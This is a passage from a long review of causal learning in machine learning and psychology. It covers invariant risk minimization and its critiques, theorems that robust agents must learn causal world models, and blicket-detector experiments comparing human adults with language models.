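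The drawback of this protection is that the method often reports no causes. With a single environment there are no differences to detect, so the empty set survives and no variable belongs to every surviving set. The same happens if the valleys differ only in the quality of their gauges, because the river then behaves the same way in both. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear systems with normally distributed noise, the method can find every direct cause if each variable other than Y is the target of a separate intervention in some environment. For some graphs, a single well-placed intervention is enough. The researcher doesn't have to know which variables the interventions changed.

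The basic version of the method assumes that no environment changes how Y responds to its causes, and that no unmeasured factor affects both Y and its recorded causes. It also requires the leftover influences on Y to have the same variance in every environment. The original river example breaks this requirement, since U has variance 1 in one valley and 4 in the other. The method would therefore reject all four sets and fail to identify rainfall as a cause.

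### Learning the features as well

A photograph poses a more basic problem, because nobody has listed the candidate causes. It consists of thousands of pixels, which don't cause one another. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to learn the variables themselves, such as an animal's shape, from such raw data.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimization* (IRM) partly for this purpose. The network has two parts: φ turns the raw input into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. Writing Rₑ for the average error in environment e, the objective is:

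- choose φ and w to make the sum of Rₑ(w∘φ) over all training environments as small as possible,
- on condition that, given φ, no other choice of w would do better in any single environment.

The condition rules out features whose relationship to the river changes from place to place. If φ passes on only the gauge reading, the best w multiplies it by 0.67 in valley A and by 0.89 in valley B, so no single w is best in both. If φ passes on rainfall, multiplying by 1 is best in both. Unlike the earlier method, IRM allows the river's other causes to vary more in one valley than in the other.

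This optimisation is too hard to solve directly for a large network, so Arjovsky and colleagues used a simplified version. It adds a penalty if scaling the network's output slightly up or down would reduce the error in any environment. This is enough in the river example because only two linear rules avoid the penalty in both valleys, the rainfall rule and the rule that always predicts the average, and the rainfall rule is more accurate.

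They tested it on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones, but they made 25% of the labels wrong, so a perfect reader of digits would score 75%. Colour matched the label in 80% of pictures in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
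| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM largely learned to ignore colour, even though colour was the better guide in both training environments. But the researchers had built the task so that one simple feature, colour, was unreliable and its reliability clearly changed between the environments.

### Loopholes in the training

The original guarantee for IRM covered linear models, and it required the number of environments to grow with the number of input dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks, which people use on images.

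In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model in which some features relate to the label in the same way in every environment and others relate to it differently in each. They showed that, in the linear case, IRM finds the right rule if there are more environments than unreliable features. Otherwise, it relies on the unreliable ones. This condition is hard to meet for photographs, which may have thousands of unreliable features, because few datasets have that many environments.

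Suppose that rain and river vary equally in both valleys, but gauge 1 has an error variance of 1 in valley A and 3 in valley B, and gauge 2 the reverse. Each gauge alone looks unreliable because its error variance differs between the valleys. Their average has an error variance of (1 + 3)/4 = 1 in both, so it passes the invariance test, and a learner trained to minimize error will use it. The learner will then fail in a valley where both gauges are inaccurate.

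The problem is worse for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that there is always a network that nearly satisfies the IRM objective and behaves almost perfectly on data like its training data, yet acts like an ordinarily trained network on almost all data that differ enough. Its accuracy is close to zero where the unreliable correlations reverse. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a network, but the objective does little to favor a better one.

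The simplified penalty has a separate flaw. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no signals, shape and colour. Shape matched the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% in the test.

| Method | Errors in training | Error in the test |
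|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM objective | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified version did worse than ordinary training because a certain blend of shape and colour cannot be improved by rescaling in either environment. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments. All three rules choose the same labels here, so the failure affects their confidence but not their accuracy.

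Benchmark results were also discouraging. Kamath and colleagues report that Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, compared methods for coping with new environments and found that ordinary training with modern networks matched the best of them. The original IRM paper gives a possible reason. When people label photographs, the picture causes the label, and annotators everywhere apply much the same rule, so the relationship is already stable. Predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray is different, because the tumour causes both. Researchers disagree about the direction of causation in ordinary classification tasks, as Lange and Kording note, and therefore about where invariance should help.

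### A hard search, and looser goals

Part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) studied the task of deciding whether any set of variables predicts Y with the same non-zero slopes in two environments, when all relationships are linear and all the correlations are known exactly. They proved that even this simplified task is *NP-hard*. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Finding the best ordinary predictor from the same correlations takes only routine arithmetic.

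This result concerns the worst case, so other methods may still work when the variables have a simpler structure. Gu and colleagues propose one that adds a penalty to ordinary training for each variable, based on how much the predictions that use it can vary between environments. With no penalty, the method gives the most accurate rule for the pooled data. Under their assumptions, it gives the causal rule when the penalty is large enough.

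A researcher may want only partial invariance. Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of photographs from one country and 70% from another. A strictly invariant rule ignores the background, even though the background would help in any new country where it matches the animal more than half the time. Someone who only wants to label photographs from similar places can use this correlation, just as the harbour master can use one to decide when to keep the boats in. Lange and Kording likewise argue for less emphasis on guaranteeing that a method recovers the causal structure and more on models that are good enough to act on.

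Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, concedes that there was limited evidence that IRM works better than ordinary training. He blames the difficulty of the optimisation and how little information a label gives about how a network reached it. He still thinks invariance is a better guide to truth than probability, and sketches a way to use it with language models. The model would answer a medical question as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist might, then keep what the answers share. He reports no test of this and acknowledges that such answers are not independent. Comparing them can reveal the influence of the framing but not a mistake that runs through the training text. If every textbook the model read had confused a symptom with a cause, all three answers would repeat the mistake.

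The main objection to training for invariance, in his view, is that enough data would cover every environment and make special methods unnecessary. He answers that new environments keep arising. The objection also assumes that the data include the right kinds of change, such as interventions.

### When stability is evidence of causation

Arjovsky and colleagues cite Woodward to support the link between invariance and causation, as does Lopez-Paz. But Woodward asks whether a relationship holds under some interventions on the cause, while training for invariance favors relationships that hold across the environments that happen to be in the data. Those environments may involve no intervention on the supposed cause.

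Two hypothetical harbours have perfect barometers, but pressure is low on 30% of days in one and 60% in the other. With the storm rates used earlier, storms follow 80% of low readings and 10% of high readings in both. Storms are much more common in the second harbour. A learner that has records of only readings and storms would find that the readings account for this difference, and that their relationship to storms is the same in both harbours. It would conclude that barometers cause storms. The unrecorded air pressure violates the method's assumptions, but the records don't show this. A third harbour, with low pressure on 30% of days and a barometer that errs on 5% of days, would reveal the mistake, because storms there would follow only 72% of low readings. The barometer's errors change the reading without changing the weather, much as an intervention would.

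Stability is therefore good evidence of causation when the differences between environments serve as experiments. Something must have changed the supposed cause without affecting Y by another route, and something must have disturbed the effects and by-products that could be mistaken for causes. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough, by which it means that they cover the range of possible interventions. The claim depends mostly on that assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments don't vary the right factors.

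Researchers need causal knowledge to decide how to split a dataset. A random split creates no differences to learn from, and splitting by an effect of the outcome Y can destroy the relationship they are looking for. Peters and colleagues looked for causes of getting a degree in the records of 4,739 American school pupils. They compared pupils who lived near a four-year college with those who lived further away, because distance came before the degree and so could not be its effect. Of 8,192 possible sets of variables, 1,565 passed the invariance test, and only test scores and having a father without a degree showed a significant influence. Both are plausible causes, but the researchers had no experiment to check them against.

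A relationship that *fails* the test may still be causal. If folate helps only people with one gene variant, and its average effect therefore differs between towns, a learner that required the same effect everywhere would reject folate as a cause. It would mistake an unstable cause for something that isn't a cause. Cheng's advice to revise the model when invariance fails, here perhaps by adding the gene, avoids this mistake.

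Invariance also doesn't determine the direction of causation. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that in their model, the data would look the same whether the label caused the stable features or the features caused the label. Arjovsky and colleagues count it as an advantage that invariance applies to laws such as the one relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, where it is hard to say what causes what. This is a gap for someone who wants to act, because the law alone doesn't determine what heating a gas will do. Heating raises the gas's pressure if the container is rigid and its volume if a piston is free to move.

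The most direct test compared invariant relationships with the results of experiments. Peters and colleagues used measurements of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of normal yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated normal yeast as one environment and the altered strains as the other. When looking for the effects of a particular gene, they left out the strain that lacked it, then used that strain to check whether deleting the gene had pushed the supposed effect into the top or bottom 1% of its normal range. The method named eight cause-and-effect pairs, and six passed this check, against 9% for random guesses and at most two of eight for each rival method. A less strict setting gave 9 correct pairs out of 21. The result is well above chance, but eight pairs are few, and the case was favourable because the environments were themselves made by intervening on other genes.

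## Does coping with change require a causal model?

Training for invariance keeps only the relationships that stay the same when conditions change. An agent could instead use a causal model to work out what a change will do. If a drought reduces rainfall in a valley, someone with the right model has to update only the part about rainfall, because each unit of rain still adds a unit to the river. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) showed that a causal model adapts much faster than a non-causal one when an intervention changes the cause.

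That makes causal models useful, but an agent might still manage without one. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", proves less than its title states. It shows only that at least one of the best possible regulators always responds to the same state in the same way, which is also true of a regulator that does the same thing in every state. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that does well under a large enough set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it.

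### Regret and local interventions

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, and its *utility* is a number that measures how good the outcome is. *Regret* is the average utility the agent loses by not following the best possible policy. If the best policy in a hospital ward gives patients 3 points of relief on average and a doctor's policy gives 2.5, the doctor's regret is 0.5. A robust agent keeps its regret low under distribution shift.

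Richens and Everitt treat shifts as interventions on the environment. A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as "set it to 0", "add 5" or "swap yes and no". Hard interventions are local, but many soft ones are not. For example, "make Y depend on X" is possible only if Y doesn't already cause X, so including it in a list of possible shifts would reveal part of the graph. The theorems also use *mixtures*, which apply different local interventions with different probabilities.

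There are three theorems:

1. If an agent chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its utility, including those that do so only through what it observes.
2. If its regret is at most δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model. When δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it. The recovered graph may lack some weak causal links but contains no false ones.
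3. Conversely, a causal model is enough to choose optimally under any soft intervention, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. Small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret.

An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains why one might expect coping with change to require a causal model. To control an outcome whatever happens, an agent has to account for the outcome's direct causes, then the causes of those, and so on back through the causal graph.

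### Reading causes from choices

The proof looks for the mixtures of shifts at which the agent's best action flips. In an example from Richens and Everitt's appendix, patients may have either of two diseases, X and Y, which a doctor can't observe. The doctor decides only whether to give a painkiller. Suppose, with invented figures, that its benefit minus its cost is:

| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
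| Without X | −4 | 1 |
| With X | 2 | 6 |

Now imagine a ward in which a treatment has cured some patients of X, while the rest have both diseases. The doctor can't tell the two groups apart, so everyone in the ward gets the same decision. The painkiller is worth 6 points to each patient with both diseases, so the doctor should give it if there are few cured patients. Suppose the doctor starts to withhold it when cured patients make up two-thirds of the ward. At that point the painkiller must be worth nothing on average. Writing *a* for its average value to the cured patients:

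2/3 × a + 1/3 × 6 = 0, so a = −3

The painkiller is worth 1 point to a patient cured of X who has Y and −4 to one who doesn't. An average of −3 therefore means that 20% of cured patients have Y, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−4) = −3. We learned this only by observing when the doctor gave a painkiller.

Three more imaginary wards complete the model:

| First group | Rest of the ward | Best choice flips when the first group reaches | Painkiller's average value to the first group | What follows for the first group |
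|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cured of X | Both diseases | 2/3 | −3 | 20% have Y |
| Given X | Neither disease | 1/2 | 4 | 50% have Y |
| Cured of Y | Both diseases | 3/4 | −2 | 33% have X |
| Given Y | Neither disease | 3/5 | 2.67 | 33% have X |

Giving people X makes Y more common, but giving them Y makes no difference to X. So X causes Y, and the table also supplies every probability in the model. In larger systems, the proof works backwards from the utility, deriving the probabilities for each variable's causes from the probabilities for that variable.

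Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and two possible actions. Either X caused Y or Y caused X, and a program had to infer which from the choices of a simulated agent. The agent chose the better action unless the worse one was within a set limit on regret, in which case it picked at random. With the limit at 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the program still found the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

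An agent's choices can thus reveal causes even if the agent is far from perfect, at least in systems this small. But random mistakes are a mild test. A doctor who was always slow to withhold painkillers would shift every flip in the same direction, making all the recovered probabilities wrong.

### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt's conclusion depends mostly on the set of shifts an agent must handle. Suppose a doctor works only in wards where everybody has been cured of X or everybody has it. The doctor needs only two rules: withhold the painkiller in the first kind of ward and give it in the second. These rules are right if fewer than 80% of the cured patients have Y, whatever the figure for the others, so they don't show whether X causes Y. The doctor needs more precise knowledge only in wards that mix cured patients with patients who have X. Richens and Everitt expect that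 agents robust to fewer shifts must still know something about causes, but their theorems don't establish how much.

The theorem also assumes that the agent *knows which shift has occurred*. Richens and Everitt reply that coping with unannounced shifts is harder, so it must require at least as much knowledge. This is correct, but the added difficulty also means that fewer agents will cope. A doctor who moves to a new ward without being told about the treatment there can't choose well unless something observable reveals it. The announcement also describes the shift in terms of particular variables, so somebody has already chosen the variables, and that choice caused much of the trouble for Woodward's account of explanation. Anyone who infers the model from the agent's choices also needs to know those variables and the agent's utility function.

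A third assumption is that the agent's action affects its utility directly, not by altering the environment. This holds when an agent labels photographs of animals, since the label doesn't change the animal, but not for most robots or most reinforcement learning.

Finally, the result holds for "almost all" problems, meaning that if a problem's probabilities and utilities are drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of an exception is zero. Exceptions occur when a variable never makes a difference to expected utility. For example, the agent can ignore X if X changes how widely Y varies but not its average, and only the average matters to the agent. Two causal routes that cancel can mislead someone who only observes, but they are not usually an exception, because the agent also has to cope with interventions that block one route, and then the other matters.

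### Actions, goals and memory

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the third assumption. They proved that robust agents must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment, as when an industrial robot moves tools and transforms products. They also identified conditions under which one robust agent's choices are enough to work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

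The method in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, a shorter version of this work, takes as given which variables the agent's decision directly affects. It recovers how the rest of the environment works by locating flips, as before, but it doesn't recover how the decision affects those variables. It also requires the agent to choose optimally, which no real agent always does.

Sometimes the environment stays the same but the agent gets new goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Researchers use "world model" in many ways (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Here it means the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

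The proof again uses the point at which a choice changes. Suppose a robot must commit in advance either to getting a door to open on more than *k* of its next 100 pushes or to getting it to open on *k* or fewer. If a competent robot switches from the first goal to the second when *k* reaches about 30, the door probably opens on about 30% of pushes.

Let P be the true probability of some next state, *n* the greatest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle, and δ its failure rate, so that its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then the error in the recovered probability is at most:

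√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, this bound is 0.14 with 51 steps and 0.05 with 401. Even an agent that often fails must have learned a good model if it can pursue long enough goals. Richens and colleagues also tested a simulated agent that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

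By contrast, an agent whose goal concerns only the next moment needs no such model. If pulling a lever opens the door more often than pressing a button, the agent can always pull the lever without knowing how often either works.

Coping with new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. Suppose the lever turns on a light and a buzzer at the same time. An agent that wants either or both only needs to know that the lever turns them on. If someone might remove the bulb, the agent also needs to know whether the light triggers the buzzer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, though the models recovered from the random agents are less accurate.

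Most real agents have to find out for themselves what has changed. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, studied agents that see only their own history. They proved that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does well in both must reach that situation with different memory contents in each environment.

Their test was a simulated corridor that ends in a fork, where the agent had to reach either the upper or the lower end. The corridor had two versions, and the "up" and "down" controls were swapped in one of them. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, worse than the 50% expected from picking a branch at random, because contradictory training kept it from settling on a branch. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, and a memoryless agent that was told whether the controls were swapped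 always succeeded.

An agent can remember whether the controls are swapped with a single yes or no, which is much less than a causal model. A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues gets closer to a causal model. If an agent's memory is enough to predict how well each action would serve a rich set of test goals, then what each action would do next can be approximately recovered from that memory. But the test goals are defined so that their values are predictions about the next state. The theorem therefore assumes most of what it concludes, and it leaves open which agents have such memories.

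### When causal structure helps

None of these theorems requires anyone to *build* causal structure into an agent. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, explains why an agent that sees the full state may not need it. If nothing hidden affects both the agent's action and the outcome, then:

P(next state | state, do(action)) = P(next state | state, action)

For example, a program trained on the doctor's records described earlier can learn the drug's true effect just by learning to predict recovery, provided its input includes how ill each patient was. It needs enough records of each action in each state, but it doesn't need a graph or a do-operator.

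Knowing the causal structure should help when those records don't cover a change the agent is considering. With 20 variables, there are 190 pairs that an agent could change together, and it may have tried none of them. If it has separately learned what each variable depends on, it can combine that knowledge to predict the result of changing a new pair.

Madapathi tested this in seven simulated systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. During training, about half of the steps included an intervention on one randomly chosen variable. A planner used a trained model to simulate each of six possible actions three steps ahead, rejected those that looked unsafe, and chose the most promising of the rest. If none looked safe, it did nothing.

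The causal model had a small network for each variable and learned which other variables fed into it. Madapathi compared it with three kinds of ordinary network without this structure. In the table, 0 marks the rate of unsafe outcomes for a planner that knows the true equations, and 1 marks the rate for one that assumes actions have no effect.

| Model | 10 variables, one changed | 10 variables, two changed | 20 variables, one changed | 20 variables, two changed |
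|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Best ordinary network | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Causal, using variables it learned itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal model that used the observed variables recovered the exact graph in all 15 runs with 10 variables, and it predicted three steps ahead more accurately than its rivals in all 396 comparisons. Its safety advantage was clearest for pairs of changes, which no model had seen in training. For single changes in the smaller systems, the advantage was no larger than the noise.

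The figures for the ordinary networks include a correction that Madapathi applied from outside the networks, which set each changed variable to its new value and left the network to predict only what followed. The networks did worse without this correction. One kind scored 0.49 instead of 0.38 on single changes in the smaller systems. But once the causal model had the right variables, adding an explicit do-operator made almost no difference (0.25 with it and 0.26 without).

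The model in the bottom row had the same structure but learned its own variables, and nothing in training made its third variable correspond to the third real one. An instruction to set the third real variable therefore changed something else inside the model. This failure illustrates Franklin-Hall's objection that Woodward's account needs some restriction on the choice of variables.

Madapathi has withdrawn the 36-fold reduction in safety violations reported in an earlier version of the paper. The causal model in that study had learned a graph with no arrows. Its main rival had failed because the test used values outside the training range, and when the values were inside that range, the rival's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. The new comparison is much more careful, but it still favours the causal model because the simulated systems have the same form as the model. It also includes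 no language models. A fairer test would use systems with hidden variables, or with mechanisms the model wasn't designed for.

### Does the agent hold the model?

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent has "learned" a causal model, meaning that its policy is *informationally equivalent* to one. Anyone with the policy could therefore answer every question that the model could be used to answer. It doesn't follow that the agent could answer them. A printed tide table contains enough information to work out the length of the lunar month, but nobody would say that the table has a theory of the moon. A doctor who had memorised when to stop giving painkillers in each ward might have no idea that X causes Y. Richens and colleagues accept this limit in the 2025 paper, where they say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

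The result is still stronger than the claim that rational agents act *as if* they had beliefs. Theorems of that kind, such as Leonard Savage's, fit beliefs and goals to an agent's choices, but the beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that one might even fit beliefs and goals to an agent that acts at random. Their own method recovers how the environment really works, so the agent must have got this information from its training or its design.

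This has consequences whether or not the agent uses a model. If a system trains only on records of two correlated variables, and the records don't show which causes the other, no training method can guarantee low regret under every shift without further assumptions, however large the network.

There is also reason to doubt that a capable agent could rely on memorised choices, since no finite table can cover the infinitely many mixtures of shifts. A compact agent that handled them all would have to calculate where its choices should change, using something equivalent to the causal probabilities. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and real agents face far fewer shifts.

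Researchers can look for a causal model inside a network, but the third theorem also suggests a test of behaviour. Unlike choices memorised for one goal, a causal model works for any goal. Suppose the painkiller becomes more expensive, so that each dose is worth one point less. In the ward that mixes patients cured of X with patients who have both diseases, the doctor should then stop giving it when cured patients make up five-ninths of the ward instead of two-thirds. A doctor who knows how common Y is among the cured patients can work this out immediately. One who has only memorised the old thresholds will wrongly keep giving the painkiller until that share reaches two-thirds.

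## How well do people and language models choose experiments?

When an agent's records don't cover a change it has to cope with, the simplest remedy is often to try something and see what happens. Lange and Kording note that much research on causal learning is about inferring causes from passive data, while people routinely make the problem easier by intervening. How much they learn depends on what they try. Psychologists have studied these choices in infants, children and adults, and researchers now give language models some of the same puzzles.

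### Infants, toddlers and rats

In the 1970s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to an infant's foot, so that kicking made the mobile move. Infants as young as three months learned to kick. Yiu and colleagues, who review these studies, argue that the infants wanted the control more than the movement. In similar experiments, infants could switch on lights by turning their heads, and they went on doing so when they no longer looked at the lights, except for a quick glance to check. They smiled and cooed when an effect followed from what they did, but not when the same effect came regardless. In a 2023 study, infants also alternated between kicking and lying still, which gave them less movement but showed them what the mobile did without a kick. (A tired infant would also stop kicking now and then, so the smiles are probably better evidence than the pauses.)

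Toddlers can learn from other people's actions too. In a 2012 study by Andrew Meltzoff and colleagues, two-year-olds watched a hand push a toy car against two blocks. One block turned on a light and the other did nothing. When the researchers asked them to turn on the light, the toddlers pushed the car against the block that had worked. Other toddlers saw the car roll against the block by itself and the light come on. They looked towards the light, so they had apparently learned the correlation, but they didn't push the car. Children start to infer from such a correlation that pushing the car will turn on the light at about four.

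Imitation explains part of the difference, because the self-moving car gave toddlers no action to copy. It doesn't explain how toddlers chose the right block after seeing a hand push the car, since the hand had pushed it against both blocks.

Yiu and colleagues relate these findings to grades of causal understanding that Woodward distinguished:

- *First-person*: an agent knows what its own actions bring about, as when an infant kicks to move the mobile.
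- *Third-person*: an agent also knows that other agents' actions have the same effects, and can learn from them.
- *Impersonal*: an agent knows that the same relationship holds when nobody acts. Someone who sees the wind shake nuts from a tree can then think of shaking the tree.

They think the grades appear in this order both in evolution and in childhood. Nearly all intelligent animals learn the effects of their own actions, but only a few imitate others, and in limited ways.

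A 2006 experiment on rats by Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues complicates this. In training, some rats saw a light that was followed on some occasions by a tone and on others by food. The light corresponded to air pressure in the barometer example, the tone to the needle, and the food to the storm. Later, these rats looked for food when they heard the tone alone. Some were then given a new lever that sounded the tone, and they looked for food less often when they had produced the tone themselves. They behaved like someone who knows that a clamped needle doesn't indicate the weather. Other rats had been trained with the tone before the light and the light before food, so that the tone could be a cause of food. Whether these rats produced the tone themselves made little difference to how often they looked for food.

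Dominic Dwyer and other critics suggested a simpler explanation in 2009, that a rat busy with a lever has less time to visit the food tray. Another possibility is that a tone right after a lever press seems to a rat like a different event from a tone on its own. Both explanations predict fewer visits whatever the rats learned earlier, so Blaisdell's interpretation depends on how reliably the effect appears after one kind of training and not the other. Even if his interpretation is correct, the rats only stopped expecting food, and none of them used what it had learned to choose a new action. But they would have reasoned about events that no one had produced, which two-year-olds apparently struggle to do, so the grades might not come in a fixed order.

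### Empowerment and the star machines

An agent that wants to find causes needs some way to decide what is worth trying. One proposal is to seek *empowerment*, which is the mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | action)

H stands for uncertainty. A light switch, used equally often in both positions, gives 1 bit. A dial with eight reliable levels of brightness gives log₂8 = 3 bits. If the dial set the brightness at random with each turn, it would give 0 bits. Empowerment is therefore high when a cause is what Woodward calls specific, like the tuning dial of a radio.

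Rewarding an agent for empowerment avoids a known problem with rewarding it for novelty. An agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck watching television static, because the static is always new. Watching it adds no empowerment, since nothing the agent does affects the static.

Yiu and colleagues argue that gaining empowerment and learning causes are nearly the same. This holds only if the actions are good interventions. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark will find considerable mutual information between taking an umbrella and rain, even though the umbrella doesn't cause the rain. The formula alone doesn't exclude such cases. Yiu and colleagues accept that people's intentional actions are not always ideal interventions, though they think many are.

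To test whether people recognise this kind of control, researchers showed three machines to 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. A narrator dropped stars into each machine's large, medium and small slots, three times per slot, and a star came out each time. The *matching* machine made a star the same size as the slot. The *constant* machine made the same size every time, and the *random* machine made any size from any slot. Participants then had to make new things themselves, using machines that now also had an extra-small slot.

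| Task | Guessing | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an extra-small star | 33% | 46% | 81% |
| Make hats of a given size | 22% | 56% | 87% |
| Make a dim light bulb | 17% | 48% | 69% |
| Keep the matching machine for work | 33% | 49% | 75% |
| Keep the matching machine for play | 33% | 31% | 59% |

In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults tried out two machines themselves. On one machine, the slots controlled the size of the stars, while their brightness was random. On the other, the slots controlled brightness, and size was random. When asked for an extra-large star, 46% of the children and 63% of the adults picked the right slot out of eight.

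Both groups clearly noticed which features they could control and applied this to hats and light bulbs they had never seen the machines make. It is less clear whether they wanted empowerment for its own sake. Most of the tasks called for a particular size or brightness, and the matching machine was the best tool for that. The question about play had no such goal, and there the children's choices were spread evenly over the three machines. More children also wanted to keep the constant machine for work than the random one (31% against 20%). Mutual information doesn't explain this difference, because it is zero for both machines, whose output doesn't depend on the choice of slot.

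### Choosing tests and seeing the results

The standard puzzle for studying how people test causes is the *blicket detector*, a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. Any blicket turns the machine on under an "or" rule, while an "and" rule requires all of them together. In earlier studies, adults who watched a fixed series of demonstrations tended to assume an "or" rule, and preschool children were better than the adults at recognising an "and" rule.

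Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked whether adults do better when they choose the tests. They recruited 306 adults and renamed the blickets "nexioms", so that nobody would recognise the puzzle. There were four objects. Half of the participants faced an "or" rule and half an "and" rule. A third of them, the explorers, tested whatever combinations they liked and stopped when they wanted to. Each observer watched one explorer's tests and results. Each proposer came up with tests but received the results of an explorer's tests instead of their own. Under the "and" rule, with 51 people in each group, the results were:

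| Group | Identified the objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 69% | 82% |
| Observers | 45% | 69% |
| Proposers | 12% | 57% |

The observers had the same evidence as the explorers, so better evidence can't explain the gap between 69% and 45%. But only the explorers could test whatever idea they had in mind at the time and continue until they were satisfied. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these advantages contributed to the gap.

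Samiei and colleagues conclude from the proposers' result that thinking up tests is not enough, and that learners need to see what their own tests do. That is plausible, but the proposers' 12% is so far below the observers' score that something else may have gone wrong. A proposer who wanted to test A and B might have received the result for C and D and taken it as the result for A and B. The evidence would then have been false, not merely second-hand. It would be a better comparison if proposers saw each result next to the test that produced it.

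The researchers measured how informative each test was by counting the explanations it ruled out. If N explanations fit the evidence before a test and M fit afterwards, the *information gain* is log₂(N/M) bits, so a test that rules out half the explanations gains 1 bit. For example, suppose a learner knows that exactly two of the objects A, B, C and D are nexioms. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, which makes 12 explanations.

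| First test | Explanations that predict "on" | Gain if on | Gain if off | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3 | 2 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.81 bits |
| A and B together | 6 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

A alone turns the machine on only if the rule is "or" and A is in the pair. A and B together turn it on under an "or" rule unless the pair is C and D, and under an "and" rule only if the pair is A and B. Testing A and B together is better on average because it splits the list of possibilities evenly.

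If the correct explanation is "A and B", testing A and B together turns the machine on and leaves six possible explanations. Testing A alone doesn't turn it on and leaves three: "A and B", "B or C" and "B or D". Testing B alone doesn't turn it on either, and leaves only "A and B". The three tests provide 1, 1 and 1.58 bits of information, for a total of log₂12 = 3.58 bits.

This learner was lucky to start with the right pair. A learner who tests the objects one at a time will see A, B and C fail. This rules out every "or" explanation but leaves all six pairs possible under the "and" rule. The study itself had 32 possible explanations, because any set of the four objects might have been the nexioms under either rule. The explorers ran about ten tests under the "and" rule and six under the "or" rule.

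### Language models at the machine

Early language models did badly at such puzzles. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) tested Google's LaMDA on a range of tasks from developmental psychology, and LaMDA did worst on causal reasoning, including blicket tasks. The paper suggested that this kind of learning may require real-world exploration and not just language. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose their own tests. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026), the models reliably found "or" rules and failed on "and" rules, much like adults.

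Samiei and colleagues ran six models on their version. An attempt counted as solved if both the objects and the rule were right.

| | "And" rule solved | "Or" rule solved | Tests per solved "and" problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult explorers | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
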